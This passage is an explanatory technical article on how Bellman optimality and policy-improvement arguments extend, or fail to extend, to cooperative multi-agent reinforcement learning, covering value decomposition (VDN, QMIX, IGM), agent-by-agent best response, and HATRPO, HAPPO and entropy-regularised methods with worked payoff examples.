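# Do Bellman optimality arguments extend from one learner to cooperative teams with decomposed value functions?

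## What does Bellman's argument prove for one decision-maker, and what changes with a team?

Reinforcement learning studies how a decision-maker can learn from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. Much of the theory goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s developed dynamic programming, a way of solving a long chain of decisions one step at a time. His reasoning shows that if no one-step change improves a policy (a rule for choosing actions), then no other change does either.

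Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same ideas to teams whose members act at the same time and share a single reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and the interacting parts of a factory as examples. Bellman's argument still covers a team if one central planner picks everybody's action, but that planner must choose among an enormous number of combinations. Engineers therefore let each agent improve its own part, or split the team's value function into smaller functions, and either shortcut can break the argument. The original proof is short, and going through it in full makes it easier to see where these shortcuts can fail.

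### One decision-maker

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP): a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0\le\gamma<1$. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted reward from a given starting state,

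$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. The discount factor keeps these sums finite: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. It also makes delay costly. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a navigation task with reward 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, where a policy that needs $d$ steps has value $\gamma^d$, so that maximising value amounts to finding the shortest path.

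Bellman's argument works with two operators, which turn one value function into another. Take any function $V$ on the states, whether or not it is the value of a real policy, and write the one-step lookahead as

$$Q^V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy operator averages the lookahead over the policy's actions, $T_\pi V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^V(s,a)$. The Bellman optimality operator takes the maximum over actions, $TV(s)=\max_a Q^V(s,a)$. A policy's own value function satisfies $T_\pi V^\pi=V^\pi$, since following $\pi$ for one step and then continuing with $\pi$ is the same as following $\pi$ from the start.

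Both operators are monotone, meaning that if $U\le V$ in every state then $TU\le TV$ in every state. Probabilities and $\gamma$ are never negative, so raising $V$ in any state cannot lower $Q^V(s,a)$ for any action, and therefore cannot lower the maximum or the average over actions.

Both are also contractions in the maximum norm $\lVert V\rVert_\infty=\max_s|V(s)|$: one application shrinks the largest gap between two functions by at least the factor $\gamma$. To see this for $T$, fix a state and let $a$ be the best action under $U$. Then

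$$TU(s)-TV(s)\le Q^U(s,a)-Q^V(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,[U(s')-V(s')]\le\gamma\lVert U-V\rVert_\infty .$$

Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the same bound on the other side. For $T_\pi$, the middle step alone gives the bound. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, each operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any start. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 applications cut the error by a factor of more than 100.

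These properties imply that a policy $\pi$ is globally optimal if $V^\pi=TV^\pi$, meaning that no one-step deviation helps in any state. Let $\sigma$ be any other policy. Since $T$ takes the best action in each state and $T_\sigma$ averages over the actions $\sigma$ might take, $T_\sigma V^\pi\le TV^\pi=V^\pi$. Because $T_\sigma$ is monotone, applying it again preserves the inequality, so $T_\sigma^2V^\pi\le T_\sigma V^\pi\le V^\pi$. Repeating this step gives $T_\sigma^nV^\pi\le V^\pi$ for every $n\ge 1$. The left side converges to $V^\sigma$ as $n$ grows, so $V^\sigma\le V^\pi$ in every state.

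The proof must also cover rival policies that use memory of past states and actions. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* do this by counting discounted visits. For any policy with memory and any starting state, some memoryless policy has the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and so earns the same expected reward from that start. Memory therefore doesn't increase the highest achievable reward. Agarwal and colleagues state the full result, which is that a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains the highest achievable value from every starting state.

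### Why one-step improvement never gets stuck

The same inequality, run upwards, gives an algorithm. Start from a policy $\pi$ with value $V^\pi$. Since $V^\pi=T_\pi V^\pi\le TV^\pi$, a policy $\pi'$ that picks the best lookahead action in each state satisfies $T_{\pi'}V^\pi=TV^\pi\ge V^\pi$. Applying $T_{\pi'}$ over and over can only push this higher, and the limit is $V^{\pi'}$, so

$$V^{\pi'}\ge TV^\pi\ge V^\pi .$$

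This is the policy improvement theorem. If $TV^\pi$ exceeds $V^\pi$ in at least one state, the new policy is strictly better there and no worse anywhere else. If it exceeds $V^\pi$ in no state, then $V^\pi=TV^\pi$ and $\pi$ is optimal. Policy iteration (evaluate, improve, repeat) therefore cannot stop at a suboptimal policy. With a fixed rule for ties, it moves through a finite set of deterministic policies and never returns to one it has left.

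Policy iteration does not get stuck when two changes raise the return only if made together. Consider an agent in a corridor with two rooms and $\gamma=0.9$. In room 1 it can leave for a reward of 1 or walk on to room 2 for no reward. In room 2 it can leave with nothing or collect 10 and leave. The current policy is to leave at once in either room, so walking on from room 1 would return 0 instead of 1. But the value function also covers room 2, although the agent never goes there, so policy iteration first switches the action in room 2 from leaving with nothing to collecting 10. In the next round, walking on from room 1 is worth $0.9\times10=9$, which is better than the 1 for leaving.

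The two changes depend on each other, but one comes after the other, and the later one raises the value of its room even without the earlier one. A check confined to the rooms that the agent visits would have missed this improvement, which is why $V^\pi=TV^\pi$ must hold in every state.

### The team as one agent

Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) set out the multi-agent MDP, the model that researchers still use for cooperative teams. In this model, $n$ agents see the same state, each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$, and all receive the same reward. The joint action is the list $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and a joint policy maps each state to a joint action.

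The proofs above assume only a finite set of actions, non-negative transition probabilities and a discount factor below 1, so they still hold when each action is a joint action of the whole team. The operator $TV(s)=\max_a Q^V(s,a)$, with the maximum now over joint actions, is still a monotone contraction. Its fixed point is the best value the team can reach, and joint policy iteration cannot stop at a lower value. Guestrin, Koller and Parr start from this view of the team as a single large MDP in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*. The equivalence also extends from planning to learning. In *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dubey and Pentland (2021) note that a central learner controlling every agent can converge to the optimal joint policy, and they credit this point to earlier work by Szepesvári and Littman.

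The drawback is the size of the maximisation. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and each application of $T$ must in principle compare all of them in every state. Maximising over one agent's action at a time, with the other nine held fixed, takes $10\times5=50$ comparisons per state.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* that the Bellman optimality equation still characterises the optimum for a team, but that using it directly takes time and memory exponential in the number of agents. They study submodular rewards, where an extra agent adds less the more the team already covers, as with drones that watch overlapping areas. Even with this structure, picking the best joint action for a single step is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Their efficient algorithm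 guarantees at least half of the optimal reward.

Central learning also has practical problems. When Sunehag and colleagues trained one network to control two agents on fairly simple tasks, it often settled on policies in which one agent did the work and the other stayed idle, because the weaker agent's exploration disturbed the stronger one and lowered the shared reward. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns exact values over known states. Their neural network had to estimate values from the agents' small views of a maze.

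### Can agents that choose independently reach the optimum?

A central planner could coordinate the agents in ways that separate agents cannot. For example, it could toss one coin and send everyone left or everyone right. Agents who draw their actions independently, given the state, follow a product policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$, which cannot reproduce the effect of that shared coin. If two agents each toss their own coin, they go in different directions half the time.

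The team doesn't need the coin to reach the optimum, though. Let $V^*$ be the fixed point of $T$ for the team. Each state has finitely many joint actions, so some joint action $a^*(s)=(a_1^*(s),\dots,a_n^*(s))$ attains the maximum in $TV^*(s)$. The policy that always plays $a^*(s)$ satisfies $T_\pi V^*=TV^*=V^*$. Since $T_\pi$ has only one fixed point, the policy's value is $V^*$, so it is globally optimal. It is also a product policy, because it is deterministic and each agent $i$ can look up $a_i^*(s)$ without seeing what the others do.

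If "both left" and "both right" tie for best, the agents must settle on one beforehand. Boutilier's paper discusses fixed conventions and learning as ways to do this. The agents then need no communication while acting.

This matters for how to read a common complaint about independent policies. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, write that methods with independent policies often miss the global optimum because they cannot cover all the modes of team behaviour. With full state information that cannot be the whole reason, since the team needs only one optimal mode and a product policy can always express one. Their other explanation seems closer to the mark, namely that learning settles on one of many equilibria and the equilibrium need not be the best. (When agents see different things, the existence proof itself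 no longer applies in this form.)

Even in a game with one state and one step, a policy can be agent-by-agent optimal without being globally optimal. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The team receives 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. When both choose A, either agent lowers the payoff to 1 by switching alone, so neither can improve the policy individually. In the corridor, one of the two changes raised the return by itself because it came later in time. Here the agents choose simultaneously, and neither change helps without the other. The full operator $T$ finds the payoff of 8 immediately because it compares joint actions.

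### Splitting the team's value function

Value decomposition represents the team's function $Q(s,a)$ as a sum or other combination of functions that each involve one or a few agents. The aim is to solve the joint maximisation with about as much computation as separate maximisations would take.

The simplest form is additive. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, use

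$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(s,a_i).$$

Each agent's action appears in only one term, so the sum is largest when every agent maximises its own term, and ten agents with five actions each need 50 evaluations. The method trains the individual functions together, from the team reward alone. The additive form is a natural fit when the team reward is itself a sum, $r_1+r_2$, and each part depends on one agent's observation and action. Even then, the long-run value may not split into one term per agent, because one agent's action now may affect the rewards the other can get later. Sunehag and colleagues present the additive form as an approximation.

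QMIX, due to Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the sum with a more flexible function $f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n)$ and requires only that it never fall when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i}\ge0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

In practice, $f_s$ is a neural network with non-negative weights. A second network sets those weights based on the state, so $Q$ can depend on the state in any way. Suppose the agents start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to the actions that maximise their own $Q_i$. Under the condition on $f_s$, no switch lowers $Q$, so the team value at the end is at least as high as at the start. Since the starting action was arbitrary, the individually greedy actions together maximise $Q$.

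Both methods rely on a weaker condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named individual-global-max (IGM). IGM holds when the agents' greedy choices on their own functions together form a joint action that maximises the team's function. Additivity implies monotonicity, and monotonicity implies IGM, but neither converse is true, as three small payoff tables show.

| Payoff for (A,A), (A,B), (B,A), (B,B) | Additive | Monotone | IGM possible |
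|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 8 | no | yes | yes |
| 2, 1, 1, 8 | no | no | yes |

In the top row, choosing B adds 3 to the payoff for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, whatever the other does. In the middle row, B is still better for each agent regardless of its partner's choice, but it adds 1 if the partner plays A and 7 if the partner plays B, which no sum of individual values can express. A monotone function can express this if each agent's value is 0 for A and 1 for B, and $f(x,y)=x+y+6xy$. In the bottom row, which is the game from the previous section, agent 1 does better with A if its partner plays A and better with B if its partner plays B. Monotonicity fails because no single ranking of agent 1's actions is right in both cases. IGM still holds, because two individual functions that both favour B lead to the payoff of 8.

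IGM by itself restricts very little when every agent knows the state. If each $Q_i$ equals 1 on agent $i$'s part of one optimal joint action and 0 elsewhere, the condition holds for any team function. (Son and colleagues write it as an equality between sets of maximisers, which is stricter when there are ties.) IGM becomes a real restriction when each $Q_i$ can depend only on what agent $i$ has observed, as in their definition.

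A method may also fail to find suitable individual functions even when they exist. Suppose two agents have three actions each, and the payoff is 10 if both choose the first action, −20 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. IGM is easy to satisfy here. But a sum fitted to this table by least squares, with all nine joint actions weighted equally, ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff, which is −10 for the first action and about −6.7 for the others. Both agents therefore avoid the first action, and the team gets 0. Son and colleagues report the same kind of failure for both VDN and QMIX in a game with three actions per agent that is neither additive nor monotone.

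A decomposition can pick the right action in a state but misestimate its value, which can lead the team to choose wrongly earlier on. Rashid and colleagues showed this with a two-step game in which agent 1 first chooses between a state that always pays 7 and a state with the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8. They trained VDN and QMIX on 5,000 episodes of purely random play so that both methods would see the whole game. VDN correctly ranked (B,B) highest in the second state but valued it at 6.51 instead of 8, so the team took the 7. QMIX learned the value 8 and took the better route. Bellman's operator passes the maximum *value* back to earlier states, but IGM only guarantees the maximising *action*. Satisfying IGM therefore doesn't guarantee that Q-learning with such functions converges to the optimum.

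Coordination graphs take a different route and keep some of the interactions between agents. Ding and colleagues define one as an undirected graph with an edge set $E$ such that

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(s,a_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in E}Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j).$$

With no edges, this is the additive form of VDN. With two agents, a single edge can represent any payoff table, including 2, 1, 1, 8, because $Q_{12}$ can be the table itself. This saves nothing over storing the table directly. The savings begin with larger teams in which most pairs of agents share no direct term.

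Guestrin and colleagues, who introduced the idea, work through four agents with $Q=Q_1(a_1,a_2)+Q_2(a_2,a_4)+Q_3(a_1,a_3)+Q_4(a_3,a_4)$, a ring-shaped graph. Agent 4 shares terms only with agents 2 and 3, so it can work out its best reply to each pair $(a_2,a_3)$ and pass on a table of the resulting values, leaving a problem with three agents. Agents 3 and 2 do the same in turn. Agent 1 then picks its best action, and the others look up their replies in reverse order. This method, called variable elimination, finds an exact maximum over joint actions. With five actions per agent, it takes 280 evaluations instead of 625. For a ring of ten agents it takes 1,030 instead of 9,765,625, though the agents have to pass messages before they act. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of neighbours an agent has when its turn comes, so a graph that joins every agent to every other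 requires the full joint maximisation.

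## If agents best-respond in turn, where do they stop?

Variable elimination finds the exact joint maximum but requires a lot of computation when many agents interact. Agents can reduce the computation by taking turns improving their own policies while the others' policies stay fixed. This needs few comparisons whatever the form of the team's value function, but it doesn't guarantee the joint maximum.

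The agents have to take turns. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives an example with one state and two agents who each choose 0 or 1. The team wants to minimize a cost, which is 0 if the agents choose differently, 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. When both are choosing 0, either agent could cut the cost to 0 by switching alone. If both switch at once, the cost rises to 2. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2 then has no reason to switch, and the cost falls to 0.

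### One agent at a time

Bertsekas builds a version of policy iteration on this idea. Stated in terms of rewards, it starts from a deterministic joint policy $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, where $\pi_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s action in state $s$. One round goes as follows.

1. Compute the value $V^\pi$ of the current joint policy, and from it the lookahead $Q^\pi(s,a)$.
2. In every state, agent 1 picks the action $\pi_1'(s)$ that maximises $Q^\pi(s,a_1,\pi_2(s),\dots,\pi_n(s))$ over $a_1$.
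3. Agent 2 does the same over $a_2$, with agent 1's new action in place and the old actions of agents 3 to $n$.
4. The remaining agents follow in order, and the next round starts from the new policy $\pi'$.

All agents use the same $V^\pi$ during a round. In a fuller form of best response, each agent computes its best long-run policy against the others before the next agent moves. Both versions can stop only where no agent can improve by changing only its own policy.

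The team's value never falls. With two agents, in every state,

$$T_{\pi'}V^\pi(s)=Q^\pi(s,\pi_1'(s),\pi_2'(s))\ge Q^\pi(s,\pi_1'(s),\pi_2(s))\ge Q^\pi(s,\pi_1(s),\pi_2(s))=V^\pi(s).$$

The first inequality holds because agent 2 chose its best reply to agent 1's new action, and the second because agent 1 chose its best reply to agent 2's old action. Each additional agent adds one more inequality of the same kind. Applying the monotone operator $T_{\pi'}$ repeatedly, as in the single-agent proof, then gives $V^{\pi'}\ge V^\pi$ in every state.

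The process also ends, because there are finitely many deterministic joint policies and the team can never return to one after a strict gain. When the value stops rising, both inequalities are equalities in every state, which means that agent 1's old action was already a best reply to agent 2's. Bertsekas needs a tie-breaking rule here, under which an agent keeps its current action whenever that action is among the best. Agent 1 therefore keeps its action, so agent 2 faces the same partner as before and keeps its action too. The joint policy stays the same, and each agent's action is a best reply to the current actions of the others.

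The rule matters in a small game where the payoff is 5 if agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, and 1 otherwise. Starting from (A,A), agent 1 is indifferent and may switch to B. Agent 2 is then indifferent too and may also switch to B. The payoff is still 1, so a program that halts when the value stops rising would halt at (B,B), although agent 1 could raise the payoff to 5 by switching back to A. With the rule, agent 1 keeps A, agent 2 switches to B, and the team gets 5 in the first round. Bertsekas notes that without the rule the policies may cycle, though their values still converge to the value of an agent-by-agent optimal policy.

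### Where Bellman's proof breaks

When the process stops, every agent $i$ satisfies

$$V^\pi(s)=\max_{a_i}Q^\pi(s,a_i,\pi_{-i}(s))\quad\text{in every state } s,$$

where $\pi_{-i}(s)$ lists the other agents' actions. Bellman's condition $V^\pi=TV^\pi$ takes the maximum over whole joint actions. The $n$ separate maxima leave out every joint action that changes two or more agents' choices, so they can all hold while $TV^\pi$ is larger than $V^\pi$.

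The single-agent proof began with the inequality $T_\sigma V^\pi\le V^\pi$ for an arbitrary rival policy $\sigma$. The separate conditions guarantee this inequality only when $\sigma$ differs from $\pi$ in one agent's policy. If $\sigma$ changes two agents' policies, $T_\sigma V^\pi$ may exceed $V^\pi$ in some state, so the proof fails at its first step.

The part of the proof that still holds shows that agent-by-agent optimality is the same as Nash equilibrium. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the separate conditions hold and agent $i$ alone switches to another policy, giving the team policy $\sigma$. Then $T_\sigma V^\pi\le V^\pi$, and applying $T_\sigma$ repeatedly gives $V^\sigma\le V^\pi$ in every state, so the switch gains nothing. Randomising or using memory would not help, because an agent whose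 teammates follow fixed memoryless policies faces an ordinary MDP. Conversely, if agent $i$'s condition fails in some state, the policy improvement theorem applied to that MDP gives agent $i$ a policy that does strictly better there and no worse elsewhere, so the original joint policy was not an equilibrium.

Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define equilibrium by the expected return $J(\pi)$, which averages the value over possible starting states. They assume that every state has a positive chance of being the start, which makes their definition agree with the state-by-state one. Without that assumption, an agent's policy could contain a mistake in a state that nobody visits without lowering $J$, as in the corridor with two rooms.

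Bertsekas's example of an equilibrium that is not optimal resembles the earlier game with payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8. The cost is 2 if the two agents choose differently, 1 if both choose 0 and 0 if both choose 1, so the team can get stuck with both choosing 0. He also uses the example to show that the order of moves can decide the outcome. Suppose agent 1 starts at 1 and agent 2 at 0. If agent 1 moves first, it switches to 0 and the team is stuck at a cost of 1. If agent 2 moves first, it switches to 1 and the cost is 0.

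### How large can the loss be?

A slightly bigger game has become a standard test. It comes from *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), and *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The team receives 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if their choices differ.

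The equilibria in which neither agent randomises are (A,A), (B,B) and (C,C), because the team's payoff falls to −20 if one agent deviates alone from any of them. There are four more in which both agents randomise, all with negative expected payoffs. Starting from (A,A), agent 1 compares 5, −20 and −20 and keeps A, and agent 2 does the same. The process therefore stops after six evaluations with a payoff of 5, a quarter of the best payoff. The full operator $T$ needs nine evaluations to reach the best payoff of 20.

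If the agents start with different actions, whoever moves first copies the other's action. If agent 1 always moves first, agent 2's initial action determines where they stop, and only three of the nine possible starts lead to (C,C).

Neither agent considers the payoff at (C,C) when comparing its options at (A,A). If that payoff were a million instead of 20, (A,A) would still be an equilibrium, so the loss has no upper limit. Capping the rewards doesn't restore the guarantee. If (A,A) gives a small reward $\varepsilon > 0$, (C,C) gives 1, and every other combination gives 0, the team can stop at (A,A) with only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

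Randomised starts are more forgiving. Liu and colleagues start both agents at probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C. Against such a partner, A has an expected payoff of −5, B of −14 and C of −12, so best response leads to (A,A). Matsunaga and colleagues report this outcome for alternating updates and for independent simultaneous ones, and write that such methods reach (C,C) only from a start that strongly favours it. For exact best response that is too pessimistic. If the partner plays each action a third of the time, C is already the best reply, at about −6.7 against −10 for B and −11.7 for A. Even from the 0.6 start, agent 1 would choose C if (C,C) paid more than 55. But a team that begins firmly at (A,A) stays there at any payoff. (Matsunaga and colleagues escape by letting later agents react to earlier ones, which the next section takes up.)

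### Can a team avoid the traps?

A follow-up paper, *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2020), compares each agent-by-agent optimal policy to a local minimum with its own region of attraction. The analogy is to coordinate descent, which minimises a function along one variable at a time and can stop where only changing several variables at once would help. The paper extends the approach to value iteration, where the agents update a value estimate along with their policies. They still converge to an agent-by-agent optimal policy, but the proof also assumes that no two policies have the same value function.

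The traps disappear if, in every state, any joint action that no agent can improve alone is also the best joint action. Additive values have this property. In coordinate descent on a function of continuous variables, strict convexity and differentiability rule out such traps. The sequential case, which Bertsekas leaves open, is harder because the lookahead $Q^\pi$ includes the value of future states, and that value would also need the right shape.

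The way the decision is divided among agents can also leave them stuck at a poor policy. In one of his examples, the agents' actions must always sum to 1. No agent can change its action alone without breaking the constraint, so every feasible policy is agent-by-agent optimal, including the worst.

One remedy is to let several agents occasionally change their actions together, perhaps in randomly chosen groups. For ten agents with five actions each, checking every pair's joint actions takes $45\times25=1{,}125$ comparisons per state. This would let the team escape any trap that two agents can leave together, but some traps require three or more agents to move at once. Bertsekas mentions random groups as a possibility and warns that optimising over many agents at once can take a great deal of computation, even if it happens rarely.

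He is fairly relaxed about the problem in practice. A team often starts from a simple rule of thumb, and he speculates that such a rule is unlikely to be agent-by-agent optimal already. In his example, two spiders on a line chase two stationary flies. The initial rule sends each spider towards its nearest fly, so both may chase the same one. When the spiders instead choose moves in turn, looking ahead on the assumption that both will follow the rule afterwards, they split up and catch the flies in the shortest possible time. The example shows that taking turns can produce coordination, but it is weak evidence of how often larger teams get trapped after several rounds.

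### The advantage decomposition lemma

Most current deep-learning methods of this kind rest on an identity about advantages. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better the joint action $a$ is than following the policy $\pi$, which may now be random. Put the agents in any order, and let $Q_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)$ be the expected value when the first $m$ agents take the given actions and the rest draw theirs from $\pi$. Then $Q_0=V^\pi$ and $Q_n=Q^\pi$. Agent $m$'s own advantage, given the actions before it, is

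$$A_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)=Q_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)-Q_{m-1}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

Adding these up, all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{m=1}^nA_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)=A_\pi(s,a).$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bases its algorithms on the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma, which writes the advantage of a joint action as the sum of each agent's advantage given the choices of the agents before it. The lemma holds for any team value function, whereas VDN and QMIX assume a particular form. It also shows how a team can improve. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier choices, the joint action has a positive advantage too.

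The converse fails because a joint improvement can include a negative term for one agent. In the 3 by 3 game, suppose the team is at (A,A) and considers (C,C). Agent 1's term is $-20-5=-25$, and agent 2's is $20-(-20)=40$. The sum is 15, as the lemma requires, but a procedure that requires every agent's term to be non-negative rejects the move at the first step. Sequential updates can therefore miss some joint improvements, even though the lemma decomposes all of them correctly.

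### What do HATRPO, HAPPO and mirror learning guarantee?

When a policy changes, the team visits different states, and advantages estimated under the old policy become less reliable. Trust region methods deal with this by limiting the size of each step. Kuba and colleagues extend the idea to teams with the bound

$$J(\pi')\ge J(\pi)+\sum_{m=1}^n\Big[L_m-C\,D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_m,\pi_m')\Big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

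Here $L_m$ is agent $m$'s expected advantage under its new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it. It is summed, with discounting, over the states that the old joint policy visits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the bound uses its largest value over all states. An agent can always make its bracketed term 0 by keeping its old policy, so if each agent maximises its term in turn, no term is negative and the return cannot fall.

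With $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty constant $C$ is 360 times the largest advantage, so the guaranteed steps are tiny. The practical algorithm HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) therefore replaces the penalty with a cap on the average divergence. HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) simplifies further by removing the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a narrow band around 1. In both, each agent reweights the estimated advantages by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated, so that it responds to their new behaviour.

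These shortcuts loosen the link to the proof. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) restores it with a more general template. Each agent in turn maximises its expected advantage minus a "drift" penalty, within some neighbourhood of its current policy. The penalty is never negative, and both its value and its slope are zero when the policy doesn't change. Because the slope is zero there, the penalty cannot cancel the gain from a small enough step in a good direction, so the process doesn't stall while an agent can still improve. HATRPO fits the template with no drift and a neighbourhood defined by its divergence cap, and HAPPO fits it because its clipping acts as a drift.

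Zhong and colleagues state that, for every algorithm in this family, the return never falls, the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, and every limit point of the policies is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact maximisation at each turn, so it doesn't establish that sampled policy gradients converge. They also write that any such method "solves the cooperative MARL [multi-agent reinforcement learning] problem". This overstates the result, because an algorithm that starts at (A,A) in the 3 by 3 game and never moves meets all three guarantees.

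Monotone improvement holds for any order of updates, but the proof of convergence to equilibrium assumes that the agents update in a random order, with every order having a positive probability. The agent that goes first responds to everyone else's current policy, so if it could still improve, the return would rise whenever it went first. Since every agent goes first some of the time, the return can settle only where no agent can improve it alone. Bertsekas's finite version uses the tie-breaking rule instead of a random order. Once the value stops rising, the earlier agents keep their policies, so every later agent also responds to the current policies.

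Kuba and colleagues contrast their random order with Bertsekas's method, which they describe as needing a fixed order and artificial in-between states. This description isn't quite fair, because Bertsekas allows the order to change from one round to the next, and his policy iteration runs on ordinary policies. Randomising the order also doesn't remove the traps. It leaves the outcome of Bertsekas's second example to chance, and in the 3 by 3 game no order gets the agents out of (A,A).

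The 2021 proof also assumes that every agent plays every action with at least a small probability $\eta$. In the 3 by 3 game, if both agents play A as often as they are allowed, A remains the best reply as long as $25(1-2\eta)>40\eta$, or $\eta<0.278$. The team can therefore stay in equilibrium around A despite this forced exploration, even if both agents play B and C more than a quarter of the time each.

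### Adding a reward for randomness

Liu and colleagues change the objective instead. They add $\alpha\sum_i\mathcal{H}(\pi_i)$ to the reward, where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random a policy is and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight on entropy. An agent's best reply is then to randomize, playing each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\bar Q_i/\alpha)$, where $\bar Q_i$ is the action's expected value given the others' policies. A joint policy in which every agent does this is a quantal response equilibrium, and agents that update in turn converge to one.

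The agents can still stop at the wrong point. Liu and colleagues report that, starting from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their algorithm ended at (A,A) with temperature 1 and at (C,C) with temperature 5. It played (C,C) 91% of the time at temperature 10, but only 56% at temperature 15. The reported probabilities imply average payoffs of about 16.5 and 3, respectively. At temperature 15, the algorithm reached the right region but randomised so much that the team earned less than the 5 it would get by staying at (A,A).

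The result at temperature 5 looks fragile. Exact updates, calculated by hand, raise the first agent's probability of A from 0.6 to 0.71 and then the second agent's to 0.85, and the team settles near (A,A). At temperature 10, the same calculation gives 0.53 and then 0.44, and ends with each agent playing C about 95% of the time, which matches the reported 91% for the pair. The escape from (A,A) at temperature 5 may therefore be partly due to sampling noise or other details of the learning algorithm.

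The result at temperature 1 also contradicts the paper's proposition that updating the agents in turn finds the best product policy for the joint regularised objective. At that temperature, the best product policy is close to (C,C), because the extra 15 in reward far outweighs any possible entropy bonus. The updates still converge to some quantal response equilibrium, but Matsunaga and colleagues also conclude that this equilibrium is not guaranteed to coincide with the optimal policy.

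### Approximate best responses in large teams

In a large team, even one agent's exact best response may be too hard to compute, so the natural goal is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent switches policies only when doing so raises the team's return by more than $\varepsilon$. The return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so agents switch fewer than $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ times in total. If each agent's computed best response may fall short of the true one by up to $\delta$, the process stops where no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon+\delta$.

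Mean-field subsampling can keep $\delta$ small without observing every agent. For example, a dispatcher's values might depend on a large fleet of identical vehicles only through the fraction $x$ that are busy. Let $Q(a,x)$ be the dispatcher's optimal value for action $a$ while the vehicles' policies stay fixed, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ times the change in $x$. The dispatcher observes $k$ randomly chosen vehicles and picks the best action for the busy fraction $\hat x$ in the sample. This loses at most $2L|x-\hat x|$. The average sampling error is at most $1/(2\sqrt k)$, so the expected loss is at most $L/\sqrt k$ per decision and $L/((1-\gamma)\sqrt k)$ over the long run. With a sample of 100 vehicles, the expected loss per decision is at most $L/10$, whether the fleet has a thousand vehicles or a million.

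The vehicles then respond to the dispatcher, and the two sides alternate. A larger sample brings the stopping point closer to an equilibrium, but not closer to the optimum if that equilibrium is poor. Even when $k$ is the size of the whole fleet, the process is ordinary alternating best response.

### When is an equilibrium at least half as good as the optimum?

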